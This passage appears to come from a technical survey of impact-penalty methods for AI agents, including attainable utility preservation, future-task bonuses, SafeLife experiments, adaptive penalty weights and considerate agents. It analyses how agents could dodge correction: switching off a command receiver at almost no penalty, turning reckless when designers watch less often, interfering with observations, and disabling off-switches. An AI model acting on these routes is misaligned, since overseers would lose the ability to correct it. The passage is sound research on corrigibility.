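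A designer can also leave the impact penalty as it is and add a separate requirement for subagents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds on an older list of conditions for an agent that accepts correction. One condition is that any subagent it creates must also obey shutdown commands. The objective of Nayebi's agent has five separate terms, in order of priority: deference to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, low impact and the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that no gain at the task can outweigh a violation of a higher term.

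The low-impact term adapts AUP for an agent that can't observe the whole state of the world. In the single-step version, it compares the expected value of each auxiliary reward before and after an action, rather than how much of that reward the agent could go on to collect. One possible auxiliary reward is 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. Whether the off-switch works is a fact about the world, so the term is closer to the twenty billion questions than to the original AUP.

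Nayebi proves that the probability of violating a safety property stays bounded for an agent that creates others, even if it has learned each term with a small error and plans slightly imperfectly. The guarantee requires those errors to be small, including in situations the training data didn't cover. It also doesn't extend to agents that someone else has modified. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever stop accepting correction, though checking one over a limited number of steps is feasible.

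## A goal that is corrected after the agent has acted

AUP is meant for designers who expect to get the goal wrong at first. Turner and colleagues describe writing a reward function as a repeated game. The designers provide a reward function, and the agent works out a policy and follows it. The designers then notice mistakes and provide a better function, and the agent continues from the state of the world at the end of the last round. The aim is to do well over the whole game, even if the agent does less well in a particular round.

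The measure of success in this game is regret. It is the most the agent could have earned for the correct goal by pursuing that goal from the beginning, minus what it earned for it.

Suppose the factory robot works for 100 steps in a room with a widget machine. Its designers ask for boxes but want widgets, which are worth 1 point for each step the machine runs. They notice the mistake after 10 steps. If the machine is intact, the robot makes widgets for the remaining 90 steps and the regret is 10. If the robot has wrecked the machine to clear a straight path to the dock, it can't make widgets and the regret is 100. No impact penalty can recover the first 10 points, which the designers lost by asking for the wrong thing, but the other 90 depend on whether the robot left the machine intact.

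Nobody has told the robot that widgets matter. But many goals need the same equipment, so an agent that stays able to pursue a range of goals is more likely to be able to pursue the right one. This argument assumes that the agent will act again after its goal is corrected. Krakovna said on AXRP that in a throwaway environment, where nobody wanted anything done afterwards, it wouldn't matter whether the vase was broken.

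### A goal revealed after a delay

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli turned this game into a problem with an exact solution. It is a kind of assistance game, in which a person and an agent share one reward function but only the person knows it. The agent starts with a probability for each possible goal. The person reveals the true goal at a random time, and the agent learns nothing more about it until then. The researchers compare the agent to a driver who, while waiting for a passenger, does well to park where many likely journeys begin.

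The solution splits the agent's total reward at the moment of correction. Before correction, the agent must act the same way whatever the true goal is, so only the average reward over the possible goals matters. After correction, it can pursue the true goal perfectly, so its attainable utility for that goal from the state it has reached matters instead. The best policy balances the average reward before correction against the attainable utility after it.

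If the correction arrives with the same probability p at every step, the agent should act as if each state were worth

(1 − p) × average reward + p × average attainable utility

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ instead of γ. Both averages weight each goal by its probability. The constant p makes the problem much easier to solve, because the agent no longer has to keep track of how long it has been waiting.

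To see the trade-off, suppose the robot's designers want boxes with probability 0.9 and widgets with probability 0.1. With the machine in the way, the robot earns 0.8 points per step for boxes. If it wrecks the machine, it earns 1 point per step for boxes but can never make widgets. An intact machine earns 1 point per step for widgets, starting one step after the robot turns to it. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

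| | Machine kept | Machine wrecked |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step before the correction | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Attainable utility for boxes | 9.80 | 10.00 |
| Attainable utility for widgets | 9.00 | 0 |
| Average attainable utility | 9.72 | 9.00 |
| Worth of the state if p = 0.5 | 5.22 | 4.95 |
| Worth of the state if p = 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.71 |

The robot keeps the machine if p is above 0.2, which means an average wait of less than five steps. If it expects to wait longer, the extra boxes are worth more than the chance of having to make widgets. A more patient robot, with γ = 0.99, keeps the machine if the average wait is below 55 steps.

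A distant correction therefore makes the best policy less careful. In the limit where no correction comes, the best policy simply maximizes the average reward. Turner's thesis rewrites the solution as a reward with a penalty, in which p/(1 − p) serves as λ, and concludes instead that the agent becomes more conservative as the expected correction moves further away. This is mistaken because p/(1 − p) shrinks to zero along with p, and a later version of the paper omits the claim.

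The earlier gridworld tests scored agents on this game, using 1,000 replacement goals. The AUP agent usually did better than the ordinary agent in Options, with a median lead of 10.3 points, but not in Damage. These scores support AUP as a rough way of playing the game, but Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli did not derive AUP, or any other existing method, as the game's solution.

They also tried a version without the absolute value, which penalizes a net gain in ability and rewards a net loss. It produced the same behaviour as AUP in both worlds. This is puzzling, because pushing the crate into the corner reduces the agent's ability to achieve most random goals, so the formula should have rewarded the push. They don't explain the result, which makes it harder to attribute AUP's scores to the absolute value.

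### Rewarding the agent for possible future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues started from the same idea in their 2020 paper. Their agent has a current task, and an unknown future task will begin in whatever state the current one leaves behind. Each possible future task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the target. On top of its ordinary reward, the agent earns

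β × D × average over future tasks of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps it would need to reach the target from its present state, and β is the weight given to future tasks. D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that, because they treat 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. If the only future task is to return to the starting state, this becomes a reward for reversibility.

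On its own, the bonus leads to interference. Their proof uses a world with two states, which could stand for a dish of sushi before and after someone eats it. By default the person eats it, and nothing can bring it back. The agent can also hold on to the dish for as long as it likes. If the two future tasks are equally likely, γ is 0.99 and β is 1, letting the person eat is worth 0.495 in later bonuses and holding the dish is worth 0.985. An uneaten dish can still become an eaten one, so the agent that holds it is ready for either task. In general, the agent interferes whenever

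F(uneaten) > (1 − γ) × F(eaten)

where F is the probability of each future task. At γ = 0.99, a 1% chance that somebody will want the uneaten dish is enough.

Krakovna and colleagues fix this with an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default policy since the start of the episode. To calculate the bonus for a future task, they have both agents set off for the target, and the first to arrive waits for the other. If the real agent needs 2 steps and the reference agent needs 5, the bonus is γ⁵. If the reference agent can never get there, the bonus is zero. The reference agent let the person eat, so the real agent earns no bonus for keeping the sushi. In the two-state world, holding the dish is now worth 0.490, less than the 0.495 for letting the person eat.

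With this change, an agent with no current task can provably never do better than by following the default policy in a deterministic world. Waiting for the reference agent can only delay the bonus, and an agent that follows the default policy never has to wait, because the reference agent is always in the same state. In a deterministic world, the method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The reference agent must run from the start of the episode. If it restarted from the real agent's previous state at every step, the real agent could save the sushi and so improve the reference agent's prospects along with its own.

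The proof fails when the world is partly random, as in the earlier example of a person who eats the sushi on 10% of days. On a task that needs the sushi, the agent gets the bonus only if the dish has survived both in its own world and in the reference agent's, and the random events in the two worlds are independent. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the agent leaves the dish alone and 0.9 if it guards the dish, so, ignoring discounting, the agent again has an incentive to interfere. Krakovna's stopgap of fixing the random seed would use the same random draws in both worlds, making the chance 0.9 in either case.

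The experiments used the sushi and crate worlds, a room with a vase on the shortest path, and two puzzles in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. The table gives the average number of bad outcomes per episode, counting interference in the sushi world and side effects in the other environments.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Crate | 2 boxes | 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
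| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the reversibility agent loses its bonus when it collects one and then has no reason to be careful with the boxes. The exact method with a reference agent avoids every bad outcome in the worlds where it could run. The network avoids most of them but needs far less memory. Krakovna and colleagues set β to the highest value at which the agent still completed its task or, for the network, earned 90% of the reward. Unlike the choice of penalty weight in the relative reachability experiments, this choice doesn't require designers to know which side effects to look for.

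### Keeping options and collecting them

In the solution to the delayed game, higher average attainable utility counts in the agent's favour, so the agent gains by acquiring new abilities as well as by keeping the ones it has.

Suppose the owner of a second widget machine next door is about to ship it away. The robot could keep it there by locking the door, which takes no time. With two machines, the robot would earn 2 points per step for widgets, so its attainable utility for widgets would rise from 9 to 18 and its average from 9.72 to 10.62. At p = 0.5, the state would be worth 5.67 instead of 5.22. The robot therefore locks the door, even though there is a 90% chance that nobody wants widgets. The calculation ignores the owner's loss because neither goal involves the owner.

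Strictly speaking, the mistake is in the list of possible goals. If every goal on it gave proper weight to other people's property, the best policy would respect the owner. But designers who could write such a list would hardly need an impact measure. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that the right probabilities are hard to specify. They also warn that an agent that shares its environment with people should perhaps not maximize its own power.

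The methods differ in how they treat the robot's gain:

| Method | The robot loses an ability it had | The robot gains a new ability |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to the delayed game | Lower score | Higher score |
| Future tasks without a reference agent | Lower score | Higher score |
| Future tasks with a reference agent | Lower score | No change |
| AUP | Lower score | Lower score |

(This assumes that the reference agent would have the first ability but not the second.)

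Maximizing options and preserving them are therefore different aims, and the regret argument fully supports neither. It explains why the robot shouldn't wreck the machine, but it gives no reason to penalize gains. If the correction is certain to arrive and the agent is certain to obey it, a more capable agent will serve the new goal better. A reason to penalize gains must come from outside the game. Amodei and colleagues offered one in 2016, when they suggested keeping an agent out of positions from which it could easily cause side effects, even where those positions would be convenient. Until the designers correct the goal, a robot with more abilities has more ways to do damage in pursuit of the wrong one.

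### Can people still give the agent a new goal?

An agent may be able to serve a new goal but never receive it. Turner and colleagues noted in 2019 that "we also must remain able to implement the correction". The delayed game excludes this problem by assuming that the agent's actions don't affect when the correction happens. The gridworld tests make the same assumption, replacing the goal at step 10 wherever the agent is.

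An agent that actually played the delayed game would prefer to have its goal corrected. In the widget example, a robot that never learns the true goal can earn at most 9 points, by wrecking the machine and delivering boxes forever. A robot that learns the goal while the machine is intact can expect 9.72 points, so it would give up as much as 0.72 points for the information.

An AUP agent whose primary reward is for delivering boxes will deliver no more of them if the designers switch it to widgets. The correction is therefore a loss under the reward the agent is maximizing now, and only the penalty could keep it from blocking the correction.

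How well the penalty works depends on how the designers correct the goal. If they have to shut the robot down first, AUP penalizes avoiding shutdown, because doing so greatly changes the robot's attainable utilities. But if they send new goals by radio and the robot switches off its receiver, it can still walk, lift and build as well as before. Its attainable utility for each auxiliary goal doesn't depend on whether anyone can tell it to pursue that goal. Even for a random goal that rewards a working receiver, attainable utility changes very little, because the robot could switch the receiver on again one step later. The penalty is therefore close to zero, even though the designers have lost control of the robot.

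An agent that is uncertain about its goal has a better reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in the off-switch game that such an agent has an incentive to leave its off switch working if it treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence about its true objective. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the agent must already be trying to maximize the person's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. It instead constructs goals under which an agent accepts updates whatever it was originally asked to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the incentive also depends on the agent being unable to get the same information elsewhere. Otherwise, the agent may prefer to disable the switch, get the information, and decide for itself.

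Designers also have to notice that a correction is needed, and they have no reason to change the goal if they can't see the wrecked machine. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines assistants that share the person's reward function but can affect what the person sees. If the person picks better options more often than worse ones, but not always, the assistant can have an incentive to interfere with the person's observations.

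This suggests treating the ability to correct an agent as a separate requirement, as Nayebi does. He also proves that an agent can accept correction without benefiting people, or the reverse. To guarantee benefit, he must therefore also assume that the overseer always switches the agent off when letting it act would be worse.

### When the surroundings change

The world may change between corrections in ways that make the penalty out of date, because an agent's auxiliary Q-values reflect what it could achieve when it learned them. Turner and colleagues proposed training an agent first to handle vases, then to clean and then to make widgets, and reusing the Q-values from those tasks in the penalty for a more ambitious one. This is an appealing way to get meaningful auxiliary goals, but the Q-values are reliable only while the vases and machines stay where they were during training.

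In the first factory example, the robot lost 0.36 points for taking the short way through the machine. If the owners move the machine to the long way round, a robot with the old Q-values still loses 0.36 points for taking the short way, which is now empty, and loses nothing for driving into the machine. The penalty meant to protect the machine therefore makes the robot take the long way and wreck it.

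The gridworld agents avoided this by updating their auxiliary Q-values, along with their task values, after every step. They used a learning rate of 1, so each update completely replaced the old estimate. That suits a deterministic world but makes estimates fluctuate in a noisy one. But the proof that AUP's values converge requires learning rates that shrink over time and a world that doesn't change. If the rate averages all past experience equally, a robot that has tried an action 1,000 times needs about 1,000 more tries before new evidence counts as much as old. Q-learning updates value estimates only for the actions the agent takes, so a robot that avoids the machine's old site will never find out that it is empty unless it sometimes explores or has a world model that someone keeps up to date.

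For larger environments, Turner and his co-authors trained the auxiliary networks separately, before the task began. Turner's thesis leaves training them alongside the task to future work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes adjusting λ while the agent runs, which changes the weight given to all the outdated estimates but doesn't correct any of them.

The auxiliary goals can go out of date even when the Q-values are accurate. If the owners install a new kind of machine, a random goal drawn earlier doesn't define rewards for states that include it. If the designers fill this gap by making the goals ignore the new machine, the agent can wreck it without affecting any goal. An agent with an auxiliary goal about widgets will also keep protecting the old machine after the factory has stopped making widgets.

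The network version of the future-tasks method has a partial remedy. It draws its targets from a stored set of 100 states that the agent has visited. Each time the agent meets a state outside the set, there is a 1% chance that the new state replaces a randomly chosen stored one. The targets therefore come to include new machines without anyone listing them. The turnover is slow, since a given target lasts for 10,000 such encounters on average, and it depends on what the agent sees rather than on what people care about. The reference agent also helps with targets that have become impossible for reasons unrelated to the agent. The reference agent can't reach them either, so they stop affecting the bonus, provided its predictions are up to date.

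Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced system might also change the features it uses to describe the world in order to improve its predictions, and designers would then lose control over how finely it distinguishes states. A goal written in terms of the old features might no longer correspond to anything. On AXRP, Krakovna said she hoped designers could define auxiliary goals using features the agent learns while doing tasks for people, since those features should include the objects people care about. She had not tried to implement this.

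Other people, including the designers, also adapt. The stepwise baseline accounts for some of this adaptation. The reference agent accounts for it less well because, like the inaction baseline, it drifts away from the real world as the actual agent keeps working.

Neither approach accounts for a change in how closely people watch the agent. If designers check on the robot at every other step, on average, p is 0.5, and the robot's best policy in the delayed game is to keep the widget machine. After months without an accident, the designers may check only once in ten steps. If the robot learns of the change, p falls to 0.1, and its best policy is to wreck the machine.

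## From SafeLife to language-model agents: the penalty in larger environments

Memory and training time already limited these methods in gridworlds of a few dozen squares. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli ran the first large test of the penalty. They used SafeLife, a set of game levels with billions of possible states, where a small disturbance can keep spreading long after the agent has moved on.

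Wainwright and Eckersley based SafeLife on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a cell's number of living neighbours determines whether it comes to life, dies or stays the same. SafeLife adds an agent that can walk, do nothing, or create or destroy a living cell next to it. The Game of Life rule doesn't apply to the eight cells around the agent, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

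The agent earns reward for making grey cells on blue tiles or for removing red cells, depending on the task. The levels also contain fragile patterns of green cells, which the reward ignores. To score side effects, the researchers compared the green cells at the end of an episode with the arrangement that would have developed without the agent, and measured how far cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other. An agent that leaves the green cells alone scores 0, and each pattern it disturbs adds about 4. The agent never observes this score.

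### An auxiliary goal made from the screen

In an environment with billions of states, an agent would need an impossible amount of experience to learn the kind of random goal used in the gridworlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli instead trained an autoencoder, a neural network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a picture of the screen into a single number, and the decoder is trained to redraw the screen from that number. They used the number as the auxiliary reward, without choosing what it should represent.

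Training had three stages:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random, and the researchers trained the autoencoder on what it saw.
2. For the next million steps, another network learned the attainable utility of the encoder's goal.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, they froze that network and trained the agent on the SafeLife reward minus λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|, while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

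This version has no scale and no inaction rollout. The learned Q-values can still reflect delayed effects, because a move that sets off a chain of dying cells may change what the agent can earn later. But the discount factor was 0.97, so a reward 100 steps away counted for only about 5% of its value.

The paper also proves a limit on the penalty for changes that are easy to reverse. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, its attainable utilities in the two states differ by at most 1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹, for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1. For a crate that the agent could push back in three steps, the difference is at most 2.9 out of a possible 33.

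### Results by task

The researchers compared five agents, four trained with PPO and one with DQN, both standard learning methods. The DQN agent and one PPO agent had no penalty. The third agent used AUP, and the fourth used a version of AUP that replaced the autoencoder with a random weighting of the pixels in a shrunken picture of the screen. The fifth had a starting-state penalty for every cell that differed from the beginning of the episode.

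| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | Agent with the starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells | Above PPO's | 28% | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About equal to PPO's | About 75% | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Make grey cells among more green ones | Below PPO's | 63% | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
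| Make grey cells while others appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP did worst in the middle two tasks. When the task was to remove red cells, it barely protected the green ones. In the task with more green cells, it earned less reward than PPO and took around 780 steps per episode, compared with PPO's 472.

In both of these tasks, the simple penalty prevented more damage than AUP. Nothing in those levels moves by itself, so the agent causes almost every difference from the starting state. In the last task, yellow cells appear at random, and the simple penalty counts them against the agent too. The agent under this penalty wandered erratically. AUP's clearest advantage is therefore in a world that changes without the agent, which is the more realistic case.

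The random weighting had little effect on side effects in the two tasks where AUP was also weak. The results for the last task are confusing, because the paper first reports that the agent using this weighting did extremely poorly, and then that it matched AUP's reward and cut side effects by 48% compared with PPO. The first statement is probably a mistake, since the paper's discussion also says the agent worked well there.

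The exact percentages may not hold for other levels. In a second experiment on the easiest task, with the same default settings but different sets of levels, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's instead of 28%. Turner notes in his summary of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that results varied a great deal between sets of levels.

### Why did one goal suffice?

The penalty needed about five random goals in the crate world but only one in SafeLife, where using four or eight gave worse results. Compressing the screen into more numbers also tended to increase side effects. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suspect that destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for most goals, so that almost any single goal is enough to detect it. This doesn't explain why extra goals made the results worse. They found that goals built from more numbers were harder to learn, and a penalty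 based on badly estimated Q-values is partly noise.

The encoder may also have supplied a better goal than a random one. To help redraw the screen, a single number has to track something that varies a lot from one screen to another, and large disturbances among the cells are a likely candidate. If so, the goal wasn't truly random, even though nobody picked it.

Another puzzle is that the AUP agent learned the easiest task faster than PPO once the penalty was switched on. The researchers suggest that the penalty acted as a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides an agent towards its task. Designers normally need to know the task to write such a reward. Some of AUP's success may therefore come from the penalty helping the agent learn rather than preserving its abilities, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

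Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, were mostly enthusiastic but raised several doubts about the submitted draft. One asked whether the agents had been tested on the levels they trained on. The final version makes clear that they had, in sets of eight. In the second experiment, some agents got a new level in every episode, and AUP with a 16-number encoding still reduced side effects without losing reward. Another reviewer couldn't tell what a given percentage reduction in the side-effect score would mean outside the game, and noted that several of the main results overlapped heavily. A third noted that realistic environments may have no clear no-op and may not allow a long period of random exploration. This last problem is serious for a factory robot, which could do a lot of damage in 100,000 random steps before any penalty restrained it.

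### Choosing the penalty weight

In SafeLife, the agent was more cautious when λ was 0.5 instead of 0.1, and at still higher values it stopped moving. Turner later worked out when designers can safely start with a high λ and lower it, as Turner and colleagues had recommended for the gridworlds.

In this example, each plan has a total reward u, between 0 and 1, and a total impact I, and the agent picks the plan with the highest u − λI. The designers start at λ = 1, see the agent do nothing, and halve λ. The table includes two possible catastrophes, one with far more impact than the modest plan and one with only slightly more.

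| Plan | Reward | Impact | Value at λ = 1 | Value at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 0.7 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Catastrophe with high impact | 1 | 10 | −9 | −4 |
| Catastrophe with low impact | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

If only the high-impact catastrophe is possible, the agent switches to the modest plan and would choose the catastrophe only if λ fell below 0.033. If the low-impact catastrophe is possible, the modest plan is best only for λ between 0.6 and 0.7. Halving λ skips that range, so the agent goes straight from doing nothing to causing the catastrophe. Lindner and colleagues had warned of this danger.

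Turner's condition is a minimum ratio between the impact of catastrophes and the impact of reasonable plans. For example, suppose every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best reasonable plan earns at least 0.3 more than the worst. As designers lower λ, the agent will then start choosing reasonable plans at a value at least three times as high as the one at which it would first choose a catastrophe. If they lower λ by less than a factor of three at a time, they will see useful behaviour before the agent chooses a catastrophe.

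The starting value of λ must also be high enough, since a first guess of λ = 1 could already be too low. Turner suggested setting it by the impact of something tiny, such as making one paperclip. The reward must also have an upper limit. If a catastrophe could earn 1,000 points, the agent in the table would choose it over the modest plan at any λ below 111, despite the tenfold difference in impact. One reader preferred a fixed limit on impact because no reward, however large, would let the agent exceed it.

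This works only if the measure assigns far more impact to catastrophes, and Turner conceded that designers would have to judge informally whether it does. The attainable-utility penalty doesn't always assign them more. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of shutdown, seizing control incurred the same penalty as buying a machine.

SafeLife training changed λ in the opposite direction, from low to high. If the penalty is heavy at the start, the agent learns to stand still before it learns the task. A low starting value, however, lets the agent practise with almost no penalty for damage. That is acceptable in a game, but designers of a physical robot would need a simulator good enough for this early practice.

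### Adjusting the weight after each loss

A fixed λ can also become wrong when conditions change. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati adjust λ while the agent is running. They also replace the attainable utilities with scores from several evaluators, which can be smaller language models, simple safety checks or anything else that produces a number. They keep the comparison with a default action.

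At each step, the agent gives every available action a a score U(a). Each evaluator i gives it a score qᵢ(a), and the penalty is the total difference from the scores for the default action a₀:

Δ(a) = sum over evaluators of |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The agent takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a). It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which measures how bad the outcome was, and λ changes according to

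new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α)

where α is the average loss that the designers will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustments.

Suppose a character in a game can steal a key or walk away, which is the default. The agent scores stealing at 8 and walking away at 6. Five evaluators each score the theft 4 points away from the default, so Δ is 20. Let α = 0.15, η = 0.1 and λ = 0 at the start. The theft is a loss of 1.

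| Step | λ | Value of stealing | Value of walking away | Choice | Loss | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | Steal | 1 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 6.3 | 6.0 | Steal | 1 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.170 | 4.6 | 6.0 | Walk away | 0 | 0.155 |

If the same choice keeps coming up, λ falls by 0.015 after every step without a theft. By step 8 it is below 0.1 and the agent steals again. In the long run, 15% of its choices are thefts, because the rule keeps lowering λ until a loss occurs. Under the basic rule, λ can even become negative after enough safe steps, and the formula then rewards actions for differing from the default.

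Overman and Bayati prove that after n steps the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. In the example λ̄ is 0.1, so the limit after 100 steps is 17%. The proof makes no assumption about which situations the agent meets, even if an adversary picks them. It does assume that the default is harmless, that the agent observes every loss, and that the evaluators' scores for every other action differ from their scores for the default. If they score a theft exactly as they score walking away, no value of λ will prevent it.

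### Text games and a change of season

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures for studying whether agents behave unethically to win. The agent was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps in the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*.

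| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |

At the 15% target, violations fell by 41% (the paper calls this halving), and reward rose slightly, well within the variation between runs. In a second game, *Pendragon Rising*, the same target cut violations from 30% to 12%, but reward fell from 435 to 343.

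These results are good evidence that the rule keeps violations near a chosen level, but weaker evidence that evaluators can catch harm nobody specified. Another call to Sonnet counted the violations in every available action, and the experimenters used that count both to pick the default and to calculate the loss. An agent with access to such a count could simply subtract it from its reward.

A separate gridworld experiment compares the method with AUP more directly. An agent crosses a grid inhabited by eight species, which are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and does harm by entering an occupied cell. Here the evaluators' scores are attainable utilities, one for each species' safety, so the two methods differ only in whether λ can change. The agent earned a total reward of 62 with fixed λ and 70 with adjustable λ, at violation rates of about 22.5% and 22.9%. The violation rate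 also varied much less between runs with adjustable λ.

Overman and Bayati illustrate the difference with a pair of 70-step journeys in each season. In summer, the fixed-λ agent harmed 88 animals and the adjustable one 61. In winter, the fixed-λ agent once stood still for 33 steps and harmed 19 animals, while the adjustable one explored more and harmed 55. They consider this the right trade because less was at stake in each cell. But over the two seasons the adjustable agent harmed more animals, 116 against 107. The loss counts the steps that cause any harm, so it penalizes entering a crowded cell no more than entering a cell with one animal.

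### What the scores no longer measure

In the text games, Δ no longer measures changes in the agent's ability. AUP penalises an agent for copying a bank's passwords even if nobody recognises the danger, whereas the evaluators' penalty depends on their recognising it. But evaluators can take account of things outside the agent's reach. If they know about the polluted river, they can mark down the order that caused the pollution.

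The absolute value also loses its original justification, which was to discourage gains in power. When the scores stand for honesty or fairness, the same formula penalises an action for being more honest than the default.

Overman and Bayati list several limits of their method. The most important concerns rare catastrophes, because the method controls an average loss rate and learns from losses after they happen. A target of 1% permits ten losses in 1,000 steps, even if one of them is a disaster that nobody survives. They recommend monitoring individual actions separately for such cases.

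They also acknowledge that reliable reports of losses may be scarce, or may come from another fallible judge. Consistent errors in those reports don't average out the way random ones do. In the game with the key, if the judge missed every second theft, the true rate would settle at 30% while the recorded rate stayed at 15%.

### Other learned agents

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) stays closer to the original penalty. Its agent estimates the values of states in imagined situations and compares each action with doing nothing for one step. The penalty covers only negative effects, so, like the decrease-only version of AUP, it has no term that discourages an agent from gaining power.

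Recent work on language-model agents more often penalises specific kinds of conduct. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents for system administration and customer service with a reward for the outcome and a separate penalty for breaking rules. The rules include checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained on the outcome alone learned the tasks but broke the rules. Adding the penalty brought violations close to zero and kept success high. On a harder benchmark that a small model rarely solved with or without the penalty, the penalty cut harmful actions roughly sixfold. Unlike AUP, which was meant to address damage that nobody has listed, this method needs someone to write the rules down first.

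*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two systems that restrict an agent from outside by checking its tool calls, the commands a language model uses to read files, send messages or run programs. Progent gives each call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. Like the rule against breaking eggs, a flat block can prevent the agent from doing its task, which may be to send an email that nobody can recall.

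The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, also lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive, though only as advice. These labels describe what a call does to the files, not what the agent can do afterwards. A call that reads a list of passwords is read-only, but by the attainable-utility measure it could be the agent's most consequential step.

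## Whose abilities should be preserved? Measures centred on other people

The attainable-utility measure counts only what the agent could do next, not what anyone else could do. Suppose the factory robot finishes a delivery early by leaving a loaded pallet at the foot of the stairs. The robot's own abilities barely change, because it uses the ramp and can lift the pallet away in one step at any time. But the workers upstairs can't move the half-tonne pallet, so they can no longer get down to the first-aid room.

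| Attainable utility | Stairs clear | Pallet left at the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, for keeping the stairs clear | 1 | 0.996 |
| Worker, for reaching the first-aid room | 1 | 0 |

If keeping the stairs clear is the robot's only auxiliary goal and λ is 0.67, the penalty is about 0.003. A different baseline or a longer rollout would hardly raise it, because the robot has kept its abilities. The early gridworlds couldn't reveal this fault because only the agent had goals in them.

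### Rewarding the agent for what others can get

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, build other people's prospects into the agent's reward. Their agent finishes its own task first, and others then act in the world it leaves behind. On each step the agent earns α₁ times its primary reward. On the last step it also earns

α₂ × γ × sum over V of P(V) × V(final state)

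Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward that someone would collect from a state onward, and P(V) is its probability. The value functions can belong to different people or be different guesses about one person, so the designers don't have to specify how many people there are. They can also represent a waterway, which would cover the river pollution that AUP leaves out. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". The agent is an ordinary reward maximiser when α₂ = 0 and works only for others when α₁ = 0.

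The future-tasks bonus of Krakovna and colleagues, without discounting or a reference agent, is a special case of this formula in which every V is the agent's own and assumes that the agent acts optimally. *Be Considerate* allows V to describe people who have different abilities and act imperfectly.

The agent has to know something about the people whose abilities it should preserve. If they act after it has left, it only needs their value functions. If everyone acts at once, it needs their reward functions instead, and the other people must follow fixed policies. In a third version, the agent knows their skills and tries to finish in a state where they can still use each skill. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest gathering such knowledge by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they did not attempt it.

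The idea was tested in a small crafting game in which two agents must each make a box. Making one takes wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. In the version where both agents act at once, the second follows a fixed routine, and the first adds the second's reward, multiplied by a weight α₂, to its own.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
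| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so it returns the key once α₂ exceeds 1/90. It loses 8 points by waiting its turn and spares the second agent a loss of 8, so it waits only if α₂ exceeds 1. An AUP agent would have no such reason to return the key, because it is about to leave the game and its own abilities end when it exits, wherever the key is.

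Separate coefficients for each person let designers favour some people over others, with odd results. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The second agent loses 20 points each time someone walks through. If the first agent gives the second a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. If it gives the second a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps the third agent out, because the fence prevents a weighted loss of 10 × 20 = 200 points. The third agent then has to take the longer path.

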